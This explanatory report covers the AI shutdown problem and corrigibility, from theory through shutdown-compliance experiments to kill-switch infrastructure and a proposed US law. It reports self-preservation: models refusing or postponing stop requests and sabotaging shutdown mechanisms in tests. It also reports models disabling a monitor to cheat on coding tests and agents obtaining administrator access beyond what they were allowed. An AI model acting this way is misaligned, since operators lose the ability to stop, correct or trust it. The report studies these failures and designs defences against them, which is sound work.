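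- It doesn't try to manipulate or deceive them.
- It tends to repair safety measures that break, such as a shutdown button, or at least reports the fault.
- It preserves their ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it modifies itself or creates new subsystems.

The last condition means that any agent a corrigible agent creates must be corrigible too. If the refund agent stops when asked but has built a payment sub-agent that ignores the same request, the refund agent isn't corrigible. The repair condition also goes beyond obedience, since an agent that noticed its stop button was disconnected would have to tell someone.

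### Why an agent may have reason to avoid shutdown

Suppose a company trains an agent to complete as many refunds as possible. It can't complete any while it is off, so staying on serves its goal. The same is true of almost any goal. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, quotes the AI researcher Stuart Russell: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Words like "want" and "prefer" in this literature describe how an agent behaves and don't imply that it has feelings.

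A simple program can't act on a reason to resist shutdown. According to Soares and colleagues, the problem arises only when an agent is capable enough to consider options such as disabling its shutdown code or misleading its operators.

Soares and colleagues reject penalising an agent for tampering with its shutdown switch, because the agent would still benefit from staying on and so would have a reason to look for a method the penalty doesn't cover. They would rather build an agent that has no such incentive than try to block each method in turn. That is a sensible aim for a company that trains models, but a company that rents a model can't redesign its goals and so still needs outside controls.

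### Utility indifference

In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagined a person guarding an AI with a finger on a detonator. A capable AI might take control of the detonator, so Armstrong looked for a way to make the AI indifferent to detonation.

A fixed reward for shutting down won't achieve this. If the reward is too small, the agent gains by preventing anyone from pressing the button. If it is too large, the agent gains by getting someone to press it, perhaps by misbehaving on purpose. In the version that Soares and colleagues analyse, a correction keeps the two outcomes equal:

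*score if pressed = shutdown score + (expected score if not pressed − expected shutdown score)*

If the agent expects 100 points when nobody presses the button and 10 for shutting down properly, the correction adds 90 points when the button is pressed. The agent then expects 100 points either way, so it won't give up any points to change the odds of a press.

The same correction removes any reason to keep the switch working. Suppose the agent is writing a sub-agent, and making it obey the button costs one point of effort. A sub-agent that ignores the button would make a shutdown go very badly, which the shutdown score reflects. These numbers are illustrative:

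| Sub-agent | Expected score if not pressed | Shutdown score | Correction | Score if pressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obeys the button | 99 | 10 | +89 | 99 |
| Ignores the button | 100 | −1,000 | +1,100 | 100 |

The agent builds the sub-agent that ignores the button. The correction fully compensates for the shutdown, however bad it would be, so saving even a tiny effort decides the choice. Soares and colleagues prove this in general and give the example of an agent writing control software for heavy machinery on a building site. This agent would accept no inconvenience to make the machines halt on command and, for the same reason, would put no effort into maintaining a switch that matters only during a shutdown.

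Another flaw in the method is that it gives the agent a reason to arrange its own shutdown whenever things go badly. Suppose a coin toss will give the agent 10 points for heads and nothing for tails, so waiting for the result is worth 5 points on average. If the agent builds a device that presses its own shutdown button on tails, the button stays unpressed only on heads. The correction for a press is then also worth 10 points, so the agent gets 10 points either way.

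*Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) describes a later variant, causal indifference, in which the agent plans for the shutdown button being pressed and for it not being pressed, but ignores its own influence on which happens. This gives the agent a reason to avoid building sub-agents that can't be stopped. It still has no incentive to keep its operators properly informed, so they may not realise that they should press the button.

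Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, propose making shutdown the agent's goal, so that if it escaped human control, it would switch itself off instead of harming people. They are less concerned than Soares and colleagues that the agent would manipulate people into shutting it down. But if software restarts every program that exits, such an agent would never stay off, and it might have a reason to attack that software.

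### The off-switch game

Uncertainty can give an agent a reason to accept oversight. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2016) considers a robot that aims to do what is best for a human but is unsure what that is. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or wait for the human to either allow the action or switch it off.

Suppose the refund agent has prepared a batch of refunds and thinks the amounts are right with probability 0.8. The batch is worth +10 to the shop if they are right and −20 if they are wrong. An operator who knows the correct amounts is available to check.

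- Acting at once is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−20) = 4.
- Switching itself off is worth 0.
- Waiting is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8, because the operator stops the batch if it is wrong.

Waiting is worth 4 more than acting because the operator knows something the agent doesn't. If the agent were certain that the amounts were right, it would expect 10 either way and gain nothing by waiting. An agent that is confidently wrong is therefore the hardest case for this approach, and it is also the agent the shop most needs to stop.

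The game assumes that the switch works. The following extension is an illustration of what happens when it may not, and isn't a published result. Let *q* be the probability that the switch stops the batch when the operator uses it. If the switch fails, the wrong refunds go out:

*value of waiting = 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (1 − q) × (−20) = 4 + 4q*

Waiting is worth 8 if the switch always works, 6 if it works half the time, and 4, the same as acting, if it never works. If Kubernetes starts a replacement that sends the same refunds, the switch has failed for the purposes of this calculation, so restart tooling can lower *q*, the probability that the switch works.

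An unreliable switch can make acting better than waiting, but only if waiting does some harm. It usually does, if only because customers get their money later. If the delay reduces the payoff by 1, the agent should wait only if the switch works more than 25% of the time. If it reduces the payoff by 3, the switch has to work more than 75% of the time. So unreliable infrastructure weakens the agent's reason to defer, even if the agent is trying to help.

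The operator's judgement matters too. If the switch is perfect but the operator decides wrongly with probability *e*, waiting is worth 8 − 12*e*, so acting is better once the operator is wrong more than a third of the time. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) works out the robot's best choice for any pattern of beliefs and human error, and finds that it depends on only five statistics.

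Others have extended the game to more realistic settings:

- In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), the human and the agent may each see only part of the situation. A request to shut down then doesn't necessarily show that stopping is best.
- *The Oversight Game* (2025) covers many steps, at each of which the agent either acts or asks. The agent's reason to ask comes from the rewards it has learned, not from uncertainty about what the human wants.
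- *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) covers several agents that are unsure which game they are playing and how rational the human is. Suitable beliefs produce deference in particular cases, which is weaker than a general result for any fleet of agents.

### Thornley's three theorems

Thornley defines the shutdown problem as designing a powerful agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. An agent that does nothing is easy to shut down, but meeting all three requirements together is hard, and he proves three theorems about why.

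The First Theorem shows that an agent will try to prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers the outcome in which the button stays unpressed, and will try to cause the press if it prefers the opposite. The proof assumes, among other conditions, that the agent thinks at least one step ahead and doesn't care about tampering for its own sake.

The Second Theorem suggests that useful agents will often have such a preference. Take an agent that discovers facts and can find from zero to five of them in either a short run or a long one. When two runs are equally long, it always prefers the one with more facts. There are 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one, and the agent can be neutral about at most six of them. In the other 30 or more, it prefers one run to the other, and so has a preference about being shut down.

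The Third Theorem shows that the more patient an agent is, the more it will sacrifice to control the shutdown button. For example, an agent that would give up 50 facts now to discover 101 at the next step would also give up those 50 facts to prevent a shutdown at that step. But patience is also part of what makes an agent useful.

These results hold only for agents that satisfy the conditions, so they don't establish that every capable agent will resist shutdown. Thornley presents them as a guide to which condition to break. One candidate is completeness, which requires that for any two outcomes the agent either prefers one or considers them equally good. His later work proposes agents that have preferences only between runs of the same length. Such an agent would care how many refunds it completed in an hour, but would have no preference between a one-hour and a two-hour run.

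### Thorstad's challenge

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) argues that such arguments need substantial extra assumptions before they support fears that AI could cause an existential catastrophe. He accepts that some models resist shutdown in some situations, but asks whether they would do so when their actions would lead to catastrophe and people had asked them to stop.

He points out that an agent usually has several goals, and respect for people's wishes may be one of them. Continuing to run could serve one goal but harm another. He compares the agent to his dog, which prefers to eat something disgusting it finds on a walk but drops it when told to. Thornley's First Theorem describes what the agent prefers before anyone has asked it to stop. A request to stop is new evidence that continuing would be harmful, and an agent that cares about human preferences won't be indifferent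 to defying it.

Thornley argues that a trained aversion to tampering might be too narrow or too weak, and that nobody understands AI systems well enough to rule this out. Thorstad replies that developers need that aversion only if the agent is already disposed to cause a catastrophe and ignore requests to stop. His point about new evidence also depends on the agent trusting the person who makes the request. Carey and Everitt note that agents designed to learn human preferences may ignore instructions if the people giving them don't act rationally or if the agents' starting beliefs are wrong.

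Thorstad argues persuasively that these theorems don't directly imply existential catastrophe. That is less reassuring to an organization running agents, because an agent can do expensive damage without doing anything it would classify as catastrophic.

Thorstad also criticises the proposed remedy because an agent with preferences only between runs of equal length may leave the length to chance, even when a longer run would let it do far more good. The researchers who train such agents acknowledge that their measure of usefulness differs from the ordinary meaning. A shop might be glad that its agent never tries to extend its own run, but less happy if the agent abandons a half-finished job at random.

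### Three conditions for human control

Carey and Everitt define a version of corrigibility that researchers can test by observing behaviour, without knowing the agent's goals. An agent is "shutdown instructable" if it meets three conditions:

- **Obedience:** whenever a person requests shutdown, the agent and all its sub-agents shut down.
- **Vigilance:** the agent ensures that the person requests shutdown whenever stopping would be better than continuing. The refund agent would fail this if it hid the wrong amounts.
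- **Caution:** people can shut the agent down without being left worse off than some acceptable baseline. This prevents an agent from protecting itself by becoming indispensable.

An agent that meets all three conditions provably does no harm on average. The definition separates the agent's decision to obey from whether shutdown actually happens, and it covers both, which matters for agents on cloud software. An agent could exit as soon as it received the request and still fail the obedience condition because a sub-agent kept running.

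Carey and Everitt's proposed algorithm enforces these conditions directly, but it requires an accurate specification of what is good for the person. They acknowledge that a developer who could provide one would have much less need for a shutdown instruction. For now, the definition is more useful for describing how an agent should behave than for building one that behaves that way.

### Hudson's recursive corrigibility

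*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2026) offers a method for turning nearly any goal into a corrigible one. The method first lets the agent refuse a shutdown request without giving anything up, so the agent has no reason to try to prevent one. It then changes the score so that the agent no longer gains by refusing.

Each action earns the long-term score the agent would expect if it refused, plus a small bonus for accepting. Hudson's example is an agent that has to cross a grid to reach a target and may receive a shutdown signal on the way. It can go straight there or take a detour to disable the signal. With illustrative numbers:

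| Action | Original score | New score |
|---|---|---|
| Go straight there and refuse shutdown | 10 | 10 |
| Go straight there and accept shutdown | 6 | 10.1 |
| Disable the signal and refuse shutdown | 9 | 9 |
| Disable the signal and accept shutdown | 9 | 9.1 |

The agent does best under the original goal by refusing to shut down. Under the new goal, it does best by going straight to its destination and accepting shutdown if the signal comes. It receives the score when it chooses the action, so it has no later reward to protect by staying on.

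Hudson extends the method to agents that create other agents. The goal is "recursive corrigibility", in which every agent down the chain is corrigible and creates only corrigible agents. The extended method also lets the agent refuse shutdown on behalf of all its descendants, and it penalizes creating a non-corrigible agent by more than the agent could gain from doing so. This addresses the failure of utility indifference, but it assumes a known list of the actions that create non-corrigible agents, and Hudson leaves a full definition of those actions to future work. Such a list would be very hard to compile for an agent that can write and run any program.

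The method also depends on infrastructure, because it discourages tampering only if tampering has some downside for the agent. Hudson therefore advises designing the shutdown channel so that disrupting it has at least a slight downside.

In one experiment, Hudson gave three language models coding tests that they could pass only by cheating, and told them that a monitor would shut them down if it detected their intention to cheat. When the models knew they could disable the monitor, they did so in 73% of runs. When the prompt gave them the transformed goal, they disabled it in only 1% of runs, but still cheated about 92% of the time. Corrigibility in this sense keeps an agent from blocking its shutdown, but doesn't make it behave well before someone shuts it down.

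### How seven models responded to a request to stop

In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) tested whether current models stop when asked. They cut off a recording of an agent at work partway through, inserted a shutdown request and recorded the model's next response. The model could stop, postpone, refuse, or ask the test software to check the request's digital signature.

The researchers used 50 tasks from each of three collections: SWE-bench Verified (software repairs), Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line jobs) and SWE-chat (real developers' sessions with coding agents). They tried six wordings of the request at ten points in each recording, for a planned total of 63,000 tests across seven models.

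A response counted as non-compliant if the model postponed, refused or tried to carry on working. Some responses did none of these but also failed to register a stop, for example because they were empty or in the wrong format. In this table, the first figure is the share of responses that registered a stop, and the figure in brackets is the share that were non-compliant:

| Model | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2 | SWE-chat |
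|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 97.4% (0.9%) | 73.9% (11.7%) | 89.9% (6.1%) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 87.6% (3.6%) | 71.5% (8.5%) | 97.4% (1.7%) |
| Kimi K3 | 96.3% (0.3%) | 94.1% (3.9%) | 93.1% (1.8%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.2% (0.6%) | 98.8% (1.1%) | 100% (0%) |
| Grok 4.6 | 100% (0%) | 99.4% (0.4%) | 98.6% (0%) |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 100% (under 0.1%) | 99.7% (0.3%) | 98.0% (0%) |
| Fable 5 | 97.1% (0.1%) | 93.9% (0%) | 99.9% (0%) |

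Most models stopped nearly every time, more often than one might expect from the theory alone. The share of registered stops matters more to an operator than the non-compliance rate. Fable 5 was never non-compliant on Terminal-Bench, but about 6% of its responses there registered no decision, and in those cases a harness waiting for a valid stop reply would not have received one.

The wording of the request affected compliance. Non-compliance was lowest in all three collections, at 1.1% or below, when the request said that the requesting team had cancelled the task. When the request was "Stop now, please", followed by an instruction not to continue, Qwen's non-compliance on SWE-chat was 18%. The requests differed in several ways, so the reason is unclear, but an operator could sensibly mention that the task is cancelled.

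### Stated reasons for not stopping

A separate AI model sorted the non-compliant responses by the reason given. On Terminal-Bench, the most common reason was that the request looked suspicious (39%). On SWE-chat, it was that the task took priority (26%). On SWE-bench, 52% of the non-compliant responses included no reason. In other responses, models said that the work was nearly finished or treated a warning about the budget as a deadline. Kimi responded to one such warning with "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget".

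These explanations come from the models and may not be the actual causes. A few cases look more like confusion than resistance. In 18.5% of non-compliant responses on SWE-chat, the model agreed to stop but chose the command for postponing.

Doubt about who sent the request explains only part of the non-compliance. The test software had already confirmed the signature before 61% of the non-compliant responses on SWE-chat, 25% on SWE-bench and 11% on Terminal-Bench. This is some evidence that agents will not always comply with a clear and authentic request, though none of the tests involved a catastrophe of the kind Thorstad discusses.

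Agents have good reason to check that a shutdown request is genuine. In a further test without signatures, Biyani and colleagues hid a shutdown request in files and query results that the agent read while working. Gemini stopped in 26 of 32 cases, Grok in 15, Fable 5 in one and Qwen in none. If the refund agent behaved like Gemini, a customer could halt it by putting a shutdown request in an email.

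Most models also complied less often with genuine requests when these were unsigned. On Terminal-Bench, Fable 5's non-compliance rose from 0% to 23% and Qwen's from 12% to 48%. Signed stop orders therefore seem worth having, both to make agents more likely to obey their operators and to help them ignore stop orders from anyone else.

### Disposition and guarantee

The ShutdownMod results show what these models tended to do in these tests. Biyani and colleagues tested only software work and goals that came from the user, and they didn't test whether an agent would try to prevent the request from being sent. AI models acting as outside judges easily recognised the SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench recordings as tests, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently. The SWE-chat recordings looked much more like real use. Other researchers have reported models resisting their own shutdown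 or protecting other models from it.

As with kill-switch drills, a perfect record over a small number of trials doesn't show that failures are rare. Fable 5's 3,000 Terminal-Bench responses came from only 50 tasks, too few to confidently rule out a failure rate of nearly 6% of tasks.

Hudson proves that the best actions under a transformed goal are corrigible. This guarantees corrigibility only for an agent that has learned that goal and always chooses the best action, and the proof can't establish that a particular neural network meets either condition. Developers can train for a corrigible disposition and measure it, but nobody has shown that any of the seven models meets the conditions for a guarantee.

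A guarantee about the model would still cover only part of a deployed agent. Biyani and colleagues point out that a model's decision to stop doesn't mean its process has shut down for good. Kubernetes' default policy restarts a process after it exits, and the new copy may never see the shutdown request that the old one obeyed.

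## From corrigibility to infrastructure requirements

If a model complies with a request to stop and Kubernetes then restarts it, the operator still has a running agent, even though neither the model nor Kubernetes has malfunctioned. Conversely, an operator can reliably stop a model that refuses every such request if the system lets them cut off its tools and remove its processes without its cooperation. Corrigibility is therefore worth measuring for the whole deployed system as well as for the model.

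A rough formula separates the contributions. Let *m* be the probability that the model stops when asked, *f* the probability that a forced stop works if it doesn't, and *h* the probability that the agent then stays stopped:

*chance of a lasting stop = [1 − (1 − m) × (1 − f)] × h*

| Deployed system | *m* | *f* | *h* | Chance of a lasting stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative model, software that always restarts it | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0 | 0% |
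| Model that always refuses, stop that holds | 0 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 98% |
| Cooperative model, stop that holds | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 99% |

With these invented numbers, cooperation adds about one percentage point. But the formula treats *f* and *h* as independent of the model, and an agent that resists could lower both if it has access to the controls.

Such resistance occurs in tests. Perez cites a study by Schlatter and colleagues that ran over 100,000 trials on thirteen models. Some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs to finish a task. Most of the models were more likely to resist when the instruction to allow shutdown was moved into the system prompt, the standing instructions that outrank a user's message. Perez also notes that these experiments are stylised, and that resistance was much rarer, at roughly 16%, in a benchmark of realistic and harmless scenarios. He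 concludes that stopping an agent has to depend on controls it can't alter or get around. In *The Unfireable Safety Kernel*, which describes their own company's software, Dobrin and Chmiel (2026) call this making corrigibility a property of the deployment instead of the agent's incentives.

### How far a controller resembles an agent that resists

An operator who kills an agent and sees it come back can't tell from that alone whether a controller restored it or the agent arranged its own return. Other actions would distinguish the two:

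| What the operator does | A controller restoring its target | An agent resisting shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Kills one copy | Starts another | May start another, if it has permission |
| Announces a stop for tomorrow | Does nothing | May disable the switch today |
| Sets the authorised number of copies to zero | Removes every copy | May try to prevent or reverse the change |

A Kubernetes controller applies a target of zero replicas the same way it applies a target of three, and it doesn't anticipate being overruled or plan around it. Saying that Kubernetes "resists shutdown" is therefore misleading, because it suggests that the operator needs to change the controller's incentives rather than the record that sets the target.

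The comparison is closer when AI agents do the repairs. Han and Boyle (2026), in *From Emergence to Reversibility*, imagine a delivery company run by several agents. Planners issue routes, checkers verify them and dispatchers send out vehicles, so a supervisor can close a region by withholding its routes. Over time the checkers start keeping verified routes for reuse, and repair agents learn to restore broken communication links. The next time the supervisor withholds a region's routes, deliveries there continue because a checker passes an old route to a dispatcher over a repaired link.

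Every agent in this hypothetical example stays within its role. If the supervisor cuts a link on purpose, a repair agent detects only a broken link and, unlike a Kubernetes controller, can search for a new path that nobody anticipated. A system could plausibly become harder to stop in this way without any agent trying to avoid shutdown.

An agent could also use an ordinary controller to make itself persistent. *AuthorityLens* (2026), a study of what agents have authority to do, includes a maintenance task in which the agent sets up a service to recover within ten seconds of a forced crash, even after a reboot. This is a reasonable task to give an agent, but if the agent could apply the same settings to its own process, the controller would restart it after every later kill without further planning by the agent.

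Controllers can also enforce limits. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) proposes controllers that compare an agent's actions with what it is authorised to do, and that cancel, isolate or escalate when the two differ. The same design may retry a task or choose a fallback when the result falls short of its goal, so its builders would have to ensure that the system treats a task stopped by an operator as cancelled rather than as a failure to repair.

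### A stopped state that automation cannot leave

Theorists often model shutdown as a state that an agent can't leave. *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents* (Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna, 2024) defines a set of "safe states" that an agent can't leave once it enters. The definition can include other conditions, such as that the agent shut down without creating remote sub-agents.

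"Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents" examines whether an agent that shuts down in one setting will also do so in a slightly different one. Suppose that every strategy within some margin of the best possible score reaches a safe state in fewer than *N* steps on average. The paper proves that in a sufficiently similar setting, every strategy within half that margin does so in fewer than *N* + 1 steps on average, provided the agent doesn't "play dead" by entering a state that closely resembles shutdown but that it can leave. Even a tiny change to the setting can remove the guarantee if it creates such a state.

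Kubernetes creates a similar situation without any deception. A container waiting five minutes for its next restart has no running process, and neither does one that has stopped for good. The list of running processes doesn't show whether anything will start the container again.

Some software already has final states that later events can't overturn. *HPC-vQPU* (2026) describes a system for running quantum-computing jobs through supercomputers. Once its central record marks a task as completed, failed or cancelled, no later observation can give it a second final outcome. After a restart, the program that manages the jobs reads that record and other evidence before acting. A stopped agent needs the same protections, so that a late message or a recovering machine can't reopen its task.

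Meta has built a controller that goes further and stops itself. Meta's *Privacy-Aware Infrastructure in the AI-Native Era* (2026) describes an AI system that classifies data, for example by working out whether a field called "age" refers to a person or to how long a computer keeps a temporary file. A controller manages the repeated attempts to improve this classifier, and it has five modes:

- Observing: it gathers evidence.
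- Maintaining: improvement continues normally.
- Conserving: gains are slowing.
- Pausing: quality has become a concern.
- Diagnosing: something fundamental may be wrong, such as the labels used to judge the classifier.

The controller can return from Pausing to normal work when quality recovers, but Meta calls Diagnosing an "absorbing state". If a systemic fault repeats, the loop halts and hands the problem to a person instead of continuing to retry. By contrast, GenBrain AI's restart script responded to repeated crashes by wiping the agent's saved state and starting again.

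Meta's controller tunes a classifier and doesn't supervise agents, so it is evidence that engineers can build such a state, but not that the state would contain a misbehaving agent. Meta says adding the feature later would have been significantly harder, which is a good reason for agent platforms to include such a state from the start.

Automation should be able to stop an agent, but only people should be able to restart it. Han and Boyle argue that stopping needs less evidence than restarting and propose giving the two powers to different people. A narrow restriction approved in advance would take effect at once and be reviewed afterwards, while restoring the service would need new evidence and independent approval. Lu would also require a checked configuration and a review of any saved state that the restarted agent will reuse. Similarly, one of the ten voluntary practices in *Key Practices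 for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, is to verify and strengthen containment before resuming agent activity. OpenAI's restart of its evaluations on 7 July is an example of what can happen without this step.

### Turning the conditions into requirements

The conditions that Soares and colleagues set for a corrigible agent, such as accepting correction and keeping its stop button working, can also guide the design of the software around it. The recorded state just described implements the requirement to tolerate a stop, and access restrictions implement the requirement not to interfere. *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* (2026) puts the controls under a separate administrative identity and, for high-risk systems, on a separate machine. The agent can request permission but can't change the policy, the audit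 trail, its resource limits or the shutdown channel.

An agent whose job is to manage infrastructure is harder to restrict. *KedgeFlow* (2026) suggests a design in which the untrusted agent proposes an action, a trusted component decides whether to approve it, and a gateway that holds the credentials carries out exactly what was approved. The agent could then propose changes to other services' restart settings, and the trusted component could reject any change to the agent's own.

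Keeping the switch in working order requires checking that it still has its intended effect, as well as that the button responds. In the delivery example, the supervisor could still withhold routes, but doing so no longer closed the region. Han and Boyle suggest keeping a "revocability record" for each control, listing what it blocks, the assumptions it relies on and which changes should trigger a new check. For the refund agent, those changes would include any new tool, sub-agent or route to the mail service.

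The condition about new subsystems calls for a register of the subsystems an agent has started, because killing the agent often leaves them running. *Built to Remember, Shipped to Forget* (2026), a study of agent systems packaged in containers, examined 22 systems that create sandboxes or resources that cost money. Of these, 14 either have no code to release what they create or release it only in shutdown code, which a forced kill skips.

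| Corrigibility condition | Infrastructure requirement | Test | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obeys a stop | A recorded stopped state that no automatic process can leave | Restart the machines and controllers, then trigger failover; no copy should return | Inference from Gunter and colleagues and from the designs of Meta and *HPC-vQPU* |
| Doesn't interfere | An agent identity that can't write to the orchestrator, the switch or its own restart settings | Sign in as the agent and attempt each change; every attempt should fail | *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* for the switch; inference for the restart settings |
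| Doesn't deceive its operators | Evidence of the stop from records that the agent can't edit | Have a test agent report that it has stopped while a job continues; the verifier should find the job | Lu |
| Keeps the switch working | Monitoring, regular drills and a new check after relevant changes | Disconnect the switch without warning; an alert should reach someone | Han and Boyle for the new checks; inference for the alert |
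| Preserves shutdown in new subsystems | Stop authority that every sub-agent inherits, and a register of everything the agent starts | Start a sub-agent two levels down, then stop the top one; both should stop | Lu for the register; inference for the inheritance |

"Inference" means that the idea comes from the source, but applying it to an orchestrated agent is an extension that nobody has tested in this form. The requirements reproduce the effects of a corrigible disposition as far as outside controls can, but they don't make the model itself corrigible.

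### A worked configuration

The refund agent can keep most of its ordinary resilience. The main addition is a stop record, stored in an account that the agent can't reach. Anyone on call can set it, but two other people have to approve clearing it.

| Setting | Resilient version | Stoppable version |
|---|---|---|
| Restart policy | Always | Always |
| Permission to change the number of copies | Operators and the agent | Operators only |
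| New agent pods | Both regions accept them | Both regions reject them during a stop |
| Failover | Frankfurt starts when Ireland doesn't respond | Frankfurt checks the stop record before starting |
| Emails and payments | The agent submits them directly, in batches | A gateway checks the stop record and releases them one at a time |
| Failed work | Temporal retries without limit | Temporal tries five times, then asks a person |
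| Grace period | 30 seconds | 5 seconds |
| Sub-agents | Separate accounts and no register | Separate accounts, a register, and a stop that covers them all |

The restart policy stays the same because a Deployment allows no other and the shop still wants a crashed agent to restart. The stop record shows whether an agent crashed or was stopped on purpose.

The order of the stop matters. The operator sets the record, and a script does the rest:

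1. The gateway refuses all further emails and payments from the agent and its sub-agents.
2. Both clusters begin rejecting new agent pods.
3. The script terminates the agent's Temporal workflows and cancels everything in the register.
4. It sets the replica count to zero in the repository and in both clusters, and revokes the agent's credentials.
5. A separate verifier looks for remaining processes, tasks and permissions.

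The gateway comes first because it stops the harm even if a later step fails. Suppose it reads the stop record every five seconds and each email takes at most one second to send. At five emails a second, no more than 30 go out after the operator sets the record. Up to 850 go out before that, during the 170 seconds of detection and decision, so at most 880 customers get the wrong amount instead of 3,000.

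If the gateway loses contact with the stop record for 30 seconds, it should refuse all requests. This makes its permission to act a 30-second lease, with the same limit of 160 emails as before.

### A drill that tests whether the stop holds

A useful drill tries to bring the agent back after it has stopped. The shop should run it on a full copy of the system, with test addresses and a test payment service:

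1. **Crash the agent without setting the stop record.** It should recover normally, which confirms that the new settings haven't broken its resilience.
2. **Create work that could outlast it.** Start a mailing of 3,000 emails and a payment sub-agent, and schedule another payment for an hour later. Program the test agent to ignore requests to exit and to report falsely that it has stopped.
3. **Have the person on call stop it,** using only the written instructions. No more than 30 emails should go out after the stop record changes.
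4. **Try to revive it.** Restart the machines and controllers, commit an unrelated change to the repository, add a new refund request to the queue, and simulate an outage in Ireland. No agent pod should start in either region.
5. **Sign in with the agent's identity.** Try to clear the stop record, raise the number of copies and change the restart settings.
6. **Wait until the scheduled payment is due.** It shouldn't go out, and the verifier should have found it beforehand.
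7. **Restart the agent properly.** One person acting alone should fail, and two should succeed. The wrong mailing shouldn't resume from its saved progress.
8. **Stop it again.** Han and Boyle count a restart as successful only if the next stop still works.

A configuration fails the drill if any email or payment goes out after the limit, even if every process has stopped. A pass applies only to the configuration tested, because a later change could add another way for the agent to return. The shop should therefore repeat the relevant steps after each change listed in the revocability record.

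### Objections and replies

These requirements reduce availability, because a mistaken stop lasts until people clear it. If the shop makes one mistaken stop a month and takes 40 minutes to gather two approvals, the agent is down for an extra eight hours a year. That's tolerable for refunds, but a service that approves card payments would need approvers on duty at all times. The agent still restarts after an ordinary crash if there is no stop record.

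Many agent systems also have less resilience to lose than this objection implies. *Built to Remember, Shipped to Forget* found that 99 of 265 systems that needed lasting state lost it on an ordinary restart, and that 88.5% of those that run work in the background had no way to resume an interrupted run. These systems still need a stop control, because an agent can restart from the beginning or leave other resources running.

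A more serious objection concerns essential services. Perez compares them to chemical plants, where cutting the power abruptly can cause the release that the shutdown was meant to prevent. Operators therefore shut a plant down in a set order to reach a defined safe state. He also describes an agent that diverts power from a country's desalination plants. Stopping the agent still leaves the plants down for days and the population without water.

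Han and Boyle express the problem as two limits. An acceptable intervention has to keep the risk of the prohibited effect at or below a ceiling *ε* and keep useful service at or above a floor *u*:

*risk ≤ ε and service ≥ u*

Switching everything off satisfies any limit on risk but fails any requirement to keep some service running. Operators can address this by building a fallback before deployment. Perez proposes a defined minimum level of service for each sector, such as enough capacity to triage patients or authorise payments, and manual controls that work without the AI. If no intervention meets both the risk limit and the service minimum, the operator has to choose between them in an emergency, which is a strong argument against giving an agent that job.

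Whoever controls the switch also gains power over everyone who depends on the agent. Dobrin and Chmiel concede that their software can't prevent an insider from misusing the operator's key. Dividing the power among more people reduces this risk but gives impostors more identities to copy. Perez describes an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and gave its administrative privileges to a stranger who had changed his display name to match the owner's.

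The best compromise is to require a second person's approval only for restarts and for stopping every agent at once. A time limit on stops would restrict abuse. When the limit expires, someone who didn't order the stop should review it, because an automatic restart would defeat the purpose of the stopped state.

The hardest objection is that a capable agent might defeat all these controls, since most of them are software. In 2017, investigators found that attackers had targeted the safety software in a Saudi petrochemical plant with malware called Triton, designed to reprogram the controllers that bring the plant to a safe state. OpenAI's agents gained administrator access to a service they were only supposed to download packages from.

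A control doesn't need to be as capable as the agent it constrains. Lu points out that a network rule can block the internet without understanding how the agent plans to complete its task, and that checking whether a process is still running is much easier than doing the agent's work. Using separate machines and identities also forces the agent to defeat several controls instead of one. But these barriers can fail together if they share a flaw or an administrator. They also depend on assumptions. *KedgeFlow*'s protections, for example, assume that its trusted components stay trustworthy and that every protected route has enforcement.

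Perez would therefore also limit the irreversible changes an agent can make before a stop takes effect. A bank could hold a transfer before settling it, and a company could keep deleted files recoverable and store copies of essential records offline. These measures give people time to act when the switch fails, but someone still has to notice that it has failed. If an agent is capable enough to hide the failure, outside controls may not be enough, and the operator would again depend on the model to comply when told to stop.

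## What laws and proposed laws require

No law currently requires the shop to make its refund agent stoppable. A European Union law will require a stop control on some AI systems starting in December 2027. A bill before the US Congress would require one from the largest AI companies.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the House on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach. The bill applies to a company that meets three conditions:

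- It operates an AI system that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, at US cloud prices, or a product that incorporates one.
- It offers that technology to others through a hosted service or something similar.
- It and its affiliates earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year.

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) would have 90 days after enactment to write a rule requiring these companies to be able to do four things:

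1. Stop inference, which means stopping the model from producing answers.
2. End users' access to the technology.
3. Suspend access for a particular account, user or pattern of use that the company or DHS considers a risk.
4. Shut the technology down.

The bill doesn't define "shut down", so it is unclear what the fourth capability adds to the first. Shutting down can't mean destroying the model, because a company under an emergency order has to preserve the model's weights (the numbers that training produced).

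*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) describes the bill as requiring companies to be able to throttle their systems and as establishing a graduated response. But under the bill's text, DHS only has to consider requiring graded measures, such as slowing a model down, disabling one of its capabilities or moving an operation that depends on it to a backup. DHS must also publish voluntary standards for shutting a system down, but these are due three months after the compulsory rule.

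DHS could issue an emergency order once it determined, after consulting the Commerce Department and the Director of National Intelligence, that a "covered incident" had occurred. There are four types:

- sabotage of a lawful shutdown instruction, or interference with one
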